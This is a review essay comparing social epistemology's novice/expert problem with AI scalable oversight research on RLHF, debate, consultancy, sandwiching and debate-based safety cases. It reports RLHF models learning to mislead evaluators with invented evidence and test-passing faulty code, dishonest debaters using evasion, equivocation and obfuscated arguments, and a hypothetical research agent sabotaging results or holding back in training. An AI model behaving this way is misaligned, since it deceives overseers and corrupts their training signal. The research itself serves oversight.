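# Exchange between social epistemologists and scalable oversight researchers

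## Judging a source that knows more: the problem both fields study

Social epistemology is the study of how knowledge depends on other people, through testimony, expertise, disagreement and institutions. Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Philosophers do most of the work in social epistemology, and machine learning researchers do most of the work in scalable oversight. In both fields, the problem is that someone must decide whether to believe a source that knows more than they do, and cannot settle the matter by checking.

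Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner every day wants to add a herbal remedy for sleep. One adviser tells him that the two are safe together. Another says that the remedy changes how his liver breaks down the blood thinner and could make him bleed. Each cites studies that he cannot evaluate. If the advisers are a doctor and a pharmacist, he faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how someone without expertise can justifiably decide which putative expert to believe. If they are two AI systems, and a company plans to train them on his verdict, he is what oversight researchers call a judge.

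### Hardwig and Goldman on the layperson's reasons

Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement, in court or out of it, that a hearer takes as a reason to believe what it says. *Social Epistemology*, an encyclopedia entry by Astola and Alfano (2024), distinguishes the case of one speaker from the case of two who disagree. A hearer with one speaker has to decide whether to trust that person, but when two disagree the hearer has to decide which to trust, because trusting either means mistrusting the other.

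*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts with a single speaker, expert A, who has evidence that the remedy is dangerous. Layperson B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make B's belief in the claim rational, even if B could not do the research or assess the results, and might not understand them. His main argument is that a stricter standard would make most beliefs irrational, because people in any complex culture together know far more than one person could verify. Under that standard, individuals would also become less rational as their culture learned more.

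B's reasons, though, concern A's competence and not the drug, so Hardwig holds that they are not evidence for p. Suppose a third person, C, has evidence that the drug is harmless. A's evidence counts against C's, but B's reasons for trusting A do not. Hardwig concedes that this view depends on a disputed notion of evidence, but most of his later points need only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

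Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, which he expects many philosophers to dislike. The layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are any good. He makes an exception for doubts about whether the expert has a financial interest, is lying, or wants to cover for colleagues. Such doubts matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments and so have less need to ask about motives.

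This is little help to the man with two advisers. Hardwig says in a footnote that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. He may ask other experts which adviser is better, though that makes him more dependent on experts. Hardwig grants that when even the best experts disagree, the layperson has no method and must either suspend belief or settle the question on some admittedly nonrational basis. The man can suspend belief, but he will still either take the remedy tonight or not.

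Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up exactly this case. An expert, for Goldman, has a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice has no opinions in the field that he is willing to rely on. Goldman asks what evidence such a person could still have for preferring one expert, and lists five sources, without claiming that the list is complete:

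1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other putative experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Arguments can help a novice in two ways, and the distinction is important for AI debate. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer believes the conclusion because he can see for himself that the premises are true and support it. If one adviser points out that both packets list the same active ingredient, the man can read the packets. But most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer instead makes an inference about the speakers. Suppose that whenever the doctor offers evidence, the pharmacist has a rebuttal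 that the doctor never manages to answer. The man cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but he can infer that the pharmacist knows more, because that best explains the pattern, and is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman calls the pattern dialectical superiority and says he means more than debating skill, though he admits that the two are hard to tell apart. A quick, smooth answer may come from mastery of the subject or from coaching, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts. Neil Levy has since objected that novices cannot apply any of the five tests well enough to solve the problem unless they already trust the right people.

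Goldman shows that counting the experts who agree with a claim can mislead. A guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence to his. The same is true of ten pharmacists who all repeat the same database entry. Another expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false, a condition usually discussed as independence. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of expert agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept.

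An outsider can often find out about a source's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The man can ask who sells the remedy. He will have much more trouble detecting a bias that a whole discipline shares, because it will also affect the agreement and credentials he might otherwise check.

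Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts, but a novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones in pharmacology seems unable to score an adviser's past answers. Goldman replies that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Likewise, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell that it is running again. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance, where lucky guesses are unlikely, must have some knowledge that others lack, and a novice can extend that credit to people whom the expert trained or vouches for. Often, though, the novice has no record to check. A juror, for example, cannot look up the witnesses' past performance.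 Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### The same problem as a training problem

Machine learning researchers came to the problem through a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

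*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training can make a model's answers more convincing to evaluators without making them much more accurate. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. In the story task, when the reward came from ratings of similar answers, human approval rose by 6 percentage points after RLHF while accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The programmers' rate of accepting wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to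 run. The models were small, and the judges had little time. Other readers could answer the story questions when given unlimited time, so the study shows what happens when people do not check well enough, which is not quite the same as being unable to check.

The argument for the harder case is more theoretical. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider tasks that lack clear success criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a future model. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones cluster where reviewers are least likely to look. Fatigue can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve fluent plans, and training on those approvals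 then favours plans that are easy to skim.

Debate is the best-known proposed remedy. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Neither system has to lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system does best by telling the truth and exposing its opponent's errors. The judge sees only the one line of attack and reply that two strong opponents chose, not every relevant argument. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single proposed answer can settle the problems in the class NP, whose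 solutions are quick to verify. The same judge presiding over a perfectly played debate can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be far larger. They present this only as an analogy, and whether people can judge such debates is an empirical question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for the theory. These are dishonest arguments that one debater can produce easily and the other cannot efficiently refute.

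Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, which is debate without an opponent, as a baseline for measuring what the opponent adds. One adviser argues for one of two answers, the judge may question the adviser for as long as seems worthwhile, and the experimenters randomly assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, since an ordinary model may be right much more often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore warns that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. It also warns that training on a weak judge's verdicts in consultancy risks amplifying the adviser's errors. The setup is artificial, but according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. Hardwig's layperson is in one too, except that he can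 have good reasons to think the adviser competent and sincere, and randomly assigning the answer removes those reasons.

Sandwiching is a way of testing oversight methods. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a research design. Experimenters pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and stop when they are satisfied. The experts then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. The experts provide a check that nobody will have once models know more than every expert. If a method keeps passing, researchers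 gain some reason to rely on it when that check is gone. The paper's own first experiment relaxed the design by using exam and reading questions with known answers in place of experts.

### Justified belief and a usable signal

The two fields want the verdict for different purposes. An epistemologist asks whether the man is justified in believing the pharmacist. An oversight researcher may ask that too, but also needs the man's verdict to serve as a training signal that makes the next version of the adviser more truthful. In the original debate proposal, the debates take place during training and a system in use can simply give its answer, so the person who relies on that answer may never hear an argument for it. Any justification they have must then come from knowing how developers trained the system, which is closer to trusting a medical school than to weighing two doctors' arguments.

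When a judge's verdicts are used to train the source, training can manufacture any cue the judge relies on. Goldman's worry about demeanour is a mild version of this problem, involving coached witnesses rather than trained AI systems. Indirect argumentative justification looks especially vulnerable. If judges reward whoever rebuts every point, training will produce systems that do so, and their rebuttals will be a sign of knowledge only if good rebuttals are harder to supply for a false claim than for a true one. Irving and colleagues' case for debate rests on nearly the same claim. Track records seem more robust, provided they are scored against events in the world and not by the judge's impression. Agreement is more vulnerable, because AI systems that share weights and training data may also share errors.

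Some mistakes are also worse than others. For the patient, wrongly trusting the reassuring adviser may be worse than wrongly trusting the alarming one, or the reverse, depending on what he needs the remedy for. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that in training, accepting a wrong answer is generally worse, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Hardwig advises suspending belief in hard cases. Similarly, in the version of debate that Bowman outlines in the talk slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the judge may decline to give a confident verdict when neither side has made a compelling case.

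Oversight researchers have a large advantage over Goldman's novice because they can set the rules their sources must follow. In a small test of debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. When shown six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With one program honest and the other lying, the honest one won 74.4% of games when the liar could change its answer, and 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. The test involved no humans or natural language, so we can infer little from it about the man and his medicines. But it does show how much a weak judge's accuracy can depend on what the source must commit to, and a layperson at a pharmacy counter has no power to impose such a rule.

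### Four grades of contact

Because the problems overlap this much, resemblance between the two fields' work is poor evidence on its own that they have learned from each other. It helps to sort their contact into four grades, from closest to loosest.

In joint work, people from both fields design a study or write a paper together. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for something like this in a 2019 paper, though they were asking social scientists, more than philosophers, to help test debate on people.

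A work in one field uses the other field's ideas if it borrows a concept, argument or result from that field and would have to change without it. An experiment that varied whether judges could see an adviser's track record, because Goldman ranks that evidence highly, would qualify. So would a philosophical argument about expertise that depended on the result of a debate experiment.

Citation alone means that a work cites the other field but does not depend on it. A reference list cannot show whether the work depends on what it cites. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), for instance, lists Goldman's paper, so it meets at least the grade of citation. Whether it deserves a higher grade depends on the role Goldman plays in its argument.

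Rediscovery means reaching a criterion that social epistemologists had already stated, without citing them. In an early example, Irving and colleagues remark that an amateur Go player can estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game, since the winner is probably stronger, even though the amateur cannot evaluate the moves. Goldman had described this kind of inference seventeen years earlier as indirect argumentative justification, but the passage does not refer to him. Rediscovery is hardly contact at all, and a missing citation does not prove that the writers had never met the idea. But it does show where one field spent effort on something the other had already published.

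## The 2019 call for social scientists and what followed it

In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, asked people from outside machine learning to help find out whether debate works. Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, starts from a simple way to teach a system human values, which is to ask people many questions about what is better or worse and train the system on their answers. People answer badly when a question triggers their biases, needs specialist knowledge or takes more calculation than they can manage. Irving and Askell would rather train on the answers people would give without those limits, and they treat debate as a way to approximate those answers.

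Debate might help a judge more than direct questioning does, because people can often follow an argument they could not have come up with. In the paper's example, someone who knows little about travel asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only that reply. If both debaters are skilled and the first could find no better objection, the judge also has evidence that any other objections to Bali were no stronger.

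But developers train the debaters only to win, so the quality of the answers depends on what persuades the judge. Debaters can win by pointing out a judge's bias if the judge gives way once it is pointed out. If the judge instead welcomes anything that confirms the bias, training will produce debaters that are very good at confirming it. Irving and Askell infer that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. There may be a threshold of ability above which debate leads towards the truth and below which it leads away. They say this is only an intuition. The zone between the two outcomes could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They did not know whether people are above or below the threshold.

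To find out, they proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. AI systems in 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, though they can now. Two human experts could already argue in front of a layperson. Researchers in human-computer interaction had long used a similar method, the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a person plays the part of the machine while hidden from the participants. The debaters in this experiment would not need to hide. The experiment would be pure social science and would require no knowledge of machine learning to run.

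### Superjudges, good tasks and seven questions

Irving and Askell hoped such experiments could do for judging what Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had done for forecasting. Tetlock found amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Much of their success came from methods that other people could learn. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for a year or more, and superforecasters did even better in teams. In the best case, researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

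The analogy between forecasters and debate judges is weakest on scoring. Forecasters build track records because events eventually show who was right, and Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence for a novice. Debate is meant for questions that have no such check. Irving and Askell therefore wanted to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and they accepted that a superjudge on those questions might not be one on others.

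They asked of any such experiment, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" matters because if honest debaters beat clumsy liars, we learn little about how they would do against a practised liar or an AI system trained on millions of debates. The paper lists nine criteria for a good task, two of them optional or merely ideal. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the false one must be plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither should have room to write out a complete proof. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical analysis. The criteria are hard to satisfy together, since people who know a field well enough to debate it may have had little practice at lying about it.

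Two other criteria have close counterparts in Goldman's paper. The judge must be able to check some facts, because nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw. Goldman similarly separated the premises a novice can assess from the esoteric ones. The task must also be free of "tells" such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra seconds it takes to invent a lie. Irving and Askell worried that these would make the judge's job too easy, and that the experiment would then overstate how well debate works with AI systems. Goldman also distrusted demeanour, but he worried that a coached witness would use it to fool the novice.

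The paper then puts seven questions to social scientists:

1. How good are untrained people, chosen at random, at judging debates?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well?
6. Would rules about what debaters may say make debates easier to judge?
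7. Do groups of judges do better than individuals, and how should they work together?

On the second question, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people given longer to think, or of known experts. Ideally, they would like a way to filter judges without an independent source of truth. But anyone who has to pick good judges without knowing the right verdicts is in much the same position as Goldman's novice. His warning about followers who merely echo a guru also applies, because judges who fall for the same trick will agree with one another.

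### The layperson who believed the liar

Irving and Askell had already tried the idea informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. They drew rectangles on the image and made claims about what was inside them, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions, until one pixel could settle the dispute. But Irving and Askell were reluctant to run a full version, because a judge could ruin the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. An honest person can do that easily, while a human liar may struggle in a way that a trained AI system might not.

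They also held a few debates between experts, and one went badly wrong. The question was whether two classes of problem in theoretical computer science, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time by following fixed steps. BPP also allows the computer to make random choices, as long as its answer is very likely to be right. To limit tells, the debaters wrote their transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, intending to show it to other lay judges later. Even the layperson, who had been there throughout, sided with the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but said so little that the honest debater never noticed the mistake, which would have been easy to correct.

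In the next debate, the judge could ask questions at any time, and other people then judged the finished transcript. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar described a fast method and attributed it to Shor's algorithm, which actually factors numbers. When the honest debater asked for the exact operation, the liar evaded the request several times. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater used theirs to establish that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, then showed that the liar's figures broke this rule. All the judges identified the liar.

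Irving and Askell say that the transcript is an illustration, not data. It does show how hard it can be to tell what a judge has relied on. Partway through, the judge remarked, "There's a lot going on here that's over my head." A judge could have followed the arithmetic at the end, which Goldman would call direct argumentative justification, or could have noticed that one debater kept avoiding a reasonable request and inferred from this who knew what they were talking about. The questionnaire covered whom the judges believed, how confident they were and how useful the questions had been, but an epistemologist would probably have added a question about why they believed the person they chose.

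### Whom the paper addressed

Irving and Askell name the fields of experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law. They do not name philosophy, although Askell is a philosopher. They do mention philosophers as possible debaters, since philosophers, like lawyers and politicians, may have some training in building misleading but consistent stories. They also list "lack of philosophical clarity" among the reasons to worry about the project. They propose more social science in response, arguing that if people's values are not tidy, researchers must study them as they are.

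The paper's 58 references include a fair amount of philosophy, much of it about values. It cites Rawls, Nelson Goodman and an encyclopedia entry on moral anti-realism. Its definition of alignment borrows the idea of reflective equilibrium but uses it more loosely than Rawls, who meant a balance between one's principles and one's judgements about cases. By the grades set out earlier, this is real use of another field's idea, but the field is moral philosophy rather than social epistemology. The paper doesn't cite Goldman's 2001 paper, even though that paper examines the same situation as the main proposed experiment, in which two experts disagree before a layperson.

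Three of the references come close to social epistemology, including Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian account of reasoning fallacies and List and Goodin's work on Condorcet's jury theorem, which bears on the seventh question. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of eleven judges will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. Irving and Askell mention this danger of making weakly bad judgements worse, but they do not discuss independence, which is the more pressing difficulty for debate. If a hundred people read the same transcript, a misleading argument that fools one of them will probably fool many.

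In the third reference, List and Pettit proved that no reasonable voting rule can always combine individual judgements on connected claims into a consistent set. Suppose a conclusion holds only if two premises are both true. Anna accepts both premises, Ben only the first and Carla only the second. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion. A debate in which different judges assess different steps of an argument could run into this problem, but Irving and Askell say only that combining judgements may be more complex than taking a vote. They cite the work of List and his co-authors more than they use it, since the question about groups of judges would stand without it.

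### The Stanford workshop and the jobs

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement published with the paper, describes a first attempt at collaboration. OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati. The participants kept meeting regularly, and OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to work on the experiments full time. Irving and Askell also thank Tetlock and several other researchers for conversations while they were writing. These people clearly influenced the paper, but neither it nor the announcement mentions a study that the two sides designed together.

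Some readers took the title to mean that AI safety had work for social scientists of every kind. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent years looking for such work later complained that this was a misreading. The scientist said the paper had created one narrow role, for people with quantitative doctorates who could program, had run large experiments and could work with machine learning researchers. There were perhaps two openings a year at most, at OpenAI, at the research organisation Ought and later at DeepMind. One applicant to DeepMind said the early questions were about neural networks and coding, and none were about research on people.

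The complaint seems right about the jobs, but the broad interpretation came from Irving and Askell themselves, who wrote that many fields were applicable and imagined a future project with thousands or tens of thousands of participants. The same critic suggested, more convincingly, that the call might have attracted few people because psychologists tend to enter the field to understand how people work, and playing the part of an AI system in someone else's protocol does not sound like that. Irving and Askell had openly described their aim as engineering rather than science, and said that they would be free to train or drop judges who did poorly. A psychologist who dropped people for reasoning badly would usually be excluding what they meant to study.

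### OpenAI's human experiments

In the second half of 2019, a small team at OpenAI, including Irving, ran the kind of trial the paper had proposed. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist when you know no physics. If you pay the physicist according to how good the answers look to you, you encourage lazy and wrong answers.

The team first planned a fairly conventional experiment. Debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The researchers would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The single-explanation baseline resembles what later researchers called consultancy, except that the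 judge could not question the adviser. The team soon dropped the plan, partly because the workers rushed. But debates still failed with very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour judging.

The team then stopped comparing averages and set a target. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and everyone involved should feel that lying put a debater at a basic disadvantage. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse people. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers ran debates among themselves, looked for ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them. They do not report success rates for these rules, so their work is good evidence that certain tricks exist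 but much weaker evidence about how often the tricks succeed or how well the remedies work. Of the seven questions, they worked mainly on the one about rules for debaters and largely set aside the ones about judges, which later experiments returned to.

In free-text debates, liars ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation. Some framed the problem misleadingly and then made a series of true statements within that frame. Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debate recursive. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to parts of the other's argument. They then pick one disputed objection, which becomes the only topic of the next round. After several rounds, they should be arguing about something small enough for the judge to assess, and whoever wins the last round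 wins the debate.

This also helped liars because short claims are ambiguous. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the liar argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and the tub would overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The liar used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged. The honest debater could explain the switch, but not reliably within 250 characters to a judge new to the subject.

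The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which step would be attacked. The honest debater asks that copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the liar's copies answer consistently, the honest debater knows which step to attack, and if they don't, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that theorists believe is larger. Unlike an AI system, a person can't be copied, so the human version relied on approximations, such as going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

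The rules also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept whatever both sides agreed on and look for evidence of a single lie, instead of weighing two whole cases. Barnes and colleagues know that the assumption may be false but argue that this does not matter for training, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under these conditions, the best strategy is to be honest. Goldman's novice cannot reason this way, because both of his experts may be wrong and no one has designed their incentives.

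### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One problem remained after all these changes. Beth Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, was confident that without friction the water must travel equally far from each, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that seemed to show one jet going further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but she could not say where the mistake was.

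A counting example shows why recursion may not help. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many items in a very long list meet some condition. Both can count short stretches exactly but can only estimate long ones. The liar's total is eight too high. When asked to break it down, the liar gives a figure for each half of the list that is about four too high, which looks like ordinary estimation error. The honest debater can't tell which half to challenge, so picks one. Each further split halves the error in the stretch under dispute, so after three rounds it is down to about one. If the list needs many more rounds, the debaters will probably end up at a stretch that the liar has counted correctly. More generally, when an argument has k errors, this kind of search is likely to end without finding an error if the number of rounds is well above log₂ k.

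By the end of 2020 the team believed that a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind, now known as an obfuscated argument, for every physics question it had been studying. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, complicated honest argument, and a judge who checks a single step of either argument will almost always find it correct.

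This is also a problem for Goldman's indirect justification, because here the dishonest debater's points go unanswered and the honest debater looks evasive. In the pipes example, a thoughtful layperson might still have preferred the short argument about perpetual motion to the long one about pressure. Barnes and colleagues considered this but did not want to rely on it, because they doubted that judges could keep weighing whole arguments against each other in subjects they did not understand.

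*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate. One system breaks its case into subclaims, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The rewards are designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The protocol works only where small changes in those probabilities would not change the overall result, and in other cases it returns no answer.

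### "Good human input" as a condition

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate, keep training it while it worked, and confine it to a setting where a few errors could not do great harm. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make the argument convincingly today. It depends on three key assumptions: that the agent does not hold back its best strategies during training, that obfuscated arguments do not win, and that there is "good human input".

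In this plan, a model that imitates human judges decides most of the debates, so the last assumption has two parts. Systematic error in the human judgements must stay within some limit, and the model must not systematically misrepresent those judgements. Random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds of training, but a shared bias will not, because the debaters can learn to exploit it. A developer could run trial debates in a field such as mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers. That might reveal little about questions nobody can check, where judges may have biases that no one has noticed. No one knows how small the systematic error would have to be, either. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

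That uncertainty was also behind the 2019 paper, and the remedies are familiar too, including better tools for judges, the right number and type of judges, and rules to block claims that people tend to misjudge. The setting has become easier in one respect, because the safety case excludes questions that involve value judgements, whereas Irving and Askell wanted to know whether debate could work on moral questions and against racial bias. But an old problem has returned. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, so a debater might use one term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss the switch. The authors also worry that some truths cannot be defended step by step, such as a researcher's sense, built up over many projects, of which experiment is worth running. A layperson might accept such a judgement because of the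 researcher's track record, but the judging procedure in the safety case does not consider track records.

### What the UK institute funds

Several people who wrote the safety case work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has since funded research on human judges. Its *Cognitive Science*, an agenda for applicants to the institute's Alignment Project fund, credits Irving and Askell with inspiring its list of problems. Applicants might test whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, let raters talk to one another, or allow them more time. The agenda also asks for experiments with people on cross-examination, which Michael and colleagues left out of their 2023 debates, and on prover-estimator debate, which it describes as empirically untested.

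One item on the agenda overlaps with Goldman's work on how non-experts judge experts. According to the agenda, people without expertise can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and the open question is whether AI systems give similar signals. The agenda mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a possible source of such signals. Signals from these tools might be harder to fake than tone, which Goldman thought easy to coach, but the item does not discuss faking.

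In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced its first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. The fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement lists cognitive science, mathematics, learning theory and economics among the fields supported, but not philosophy. Philosophers could still apply, because the institute's *Our priority research areas* invites proposals on problems outside its list, and some of the 60 projects may well involve them. The institute had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but a similar programme that year is now unlikely, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute still promises other academic grants.

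Two of the institute's researchers also helped organise a 2026 workshop for cognitive scientists. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the workshop as "a call to arms". They cite Irving and Askell to support their view that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in shaping advanced AI. One of the workshop's four questions is how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, and the organisers link three of the six planned talks to that question. They expect philosophers in the audience.

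Philosophers working on belief in AI systems have found funding elsewhere. In June 2026, Exeter College, Oxford (2026) announced that the epistemologist Mona Simion had won €2.5 million from the European Research Council for a five-year project on the epistemology of artificial intelligence, starting in April 2027.

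## Experiments on lay judges of AI advice and debate

Irving and Askell's first question in 2019 was how well untrained people judge debates. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested versions of that question with about 1,250 people. Two found that debate made lay judges more accurate. A third found no overall benefit from simpler kinds of help, and the fourth found that a debater's style could sway the verdict regardless of which side was right. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters gave the advisers different rules and compared the judges against different baselines.

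### Two advisers against one

The usual design comes from Michael and colleagues (2023), who used human debaters. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could read it and show the judge verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story but used language models as debaters, and their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate. Judges also agreed more often with a stronger consultant, which made them less accurate because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

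Both experiments test the first of Goldman's five sources of evidence, the arguments experts give. They also make that source unusually strong, because a layperson can read a verified quotation and may see directly that it supports one answer, without inferring anything from who argued better.

Those judges had no stake in what happened in the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of those views. The judges marked claims about the disease as true or false. One claim might be that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite.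 Judges could ask questions over three rounds. The consultant again argued for a randomly assigned answer.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point gap between the final scores is statistically significant. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, though judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially those who said they were more than 80% sure.

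Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the second figure is not significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may particularly help people with mainstream views, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13) and may be due to chance.

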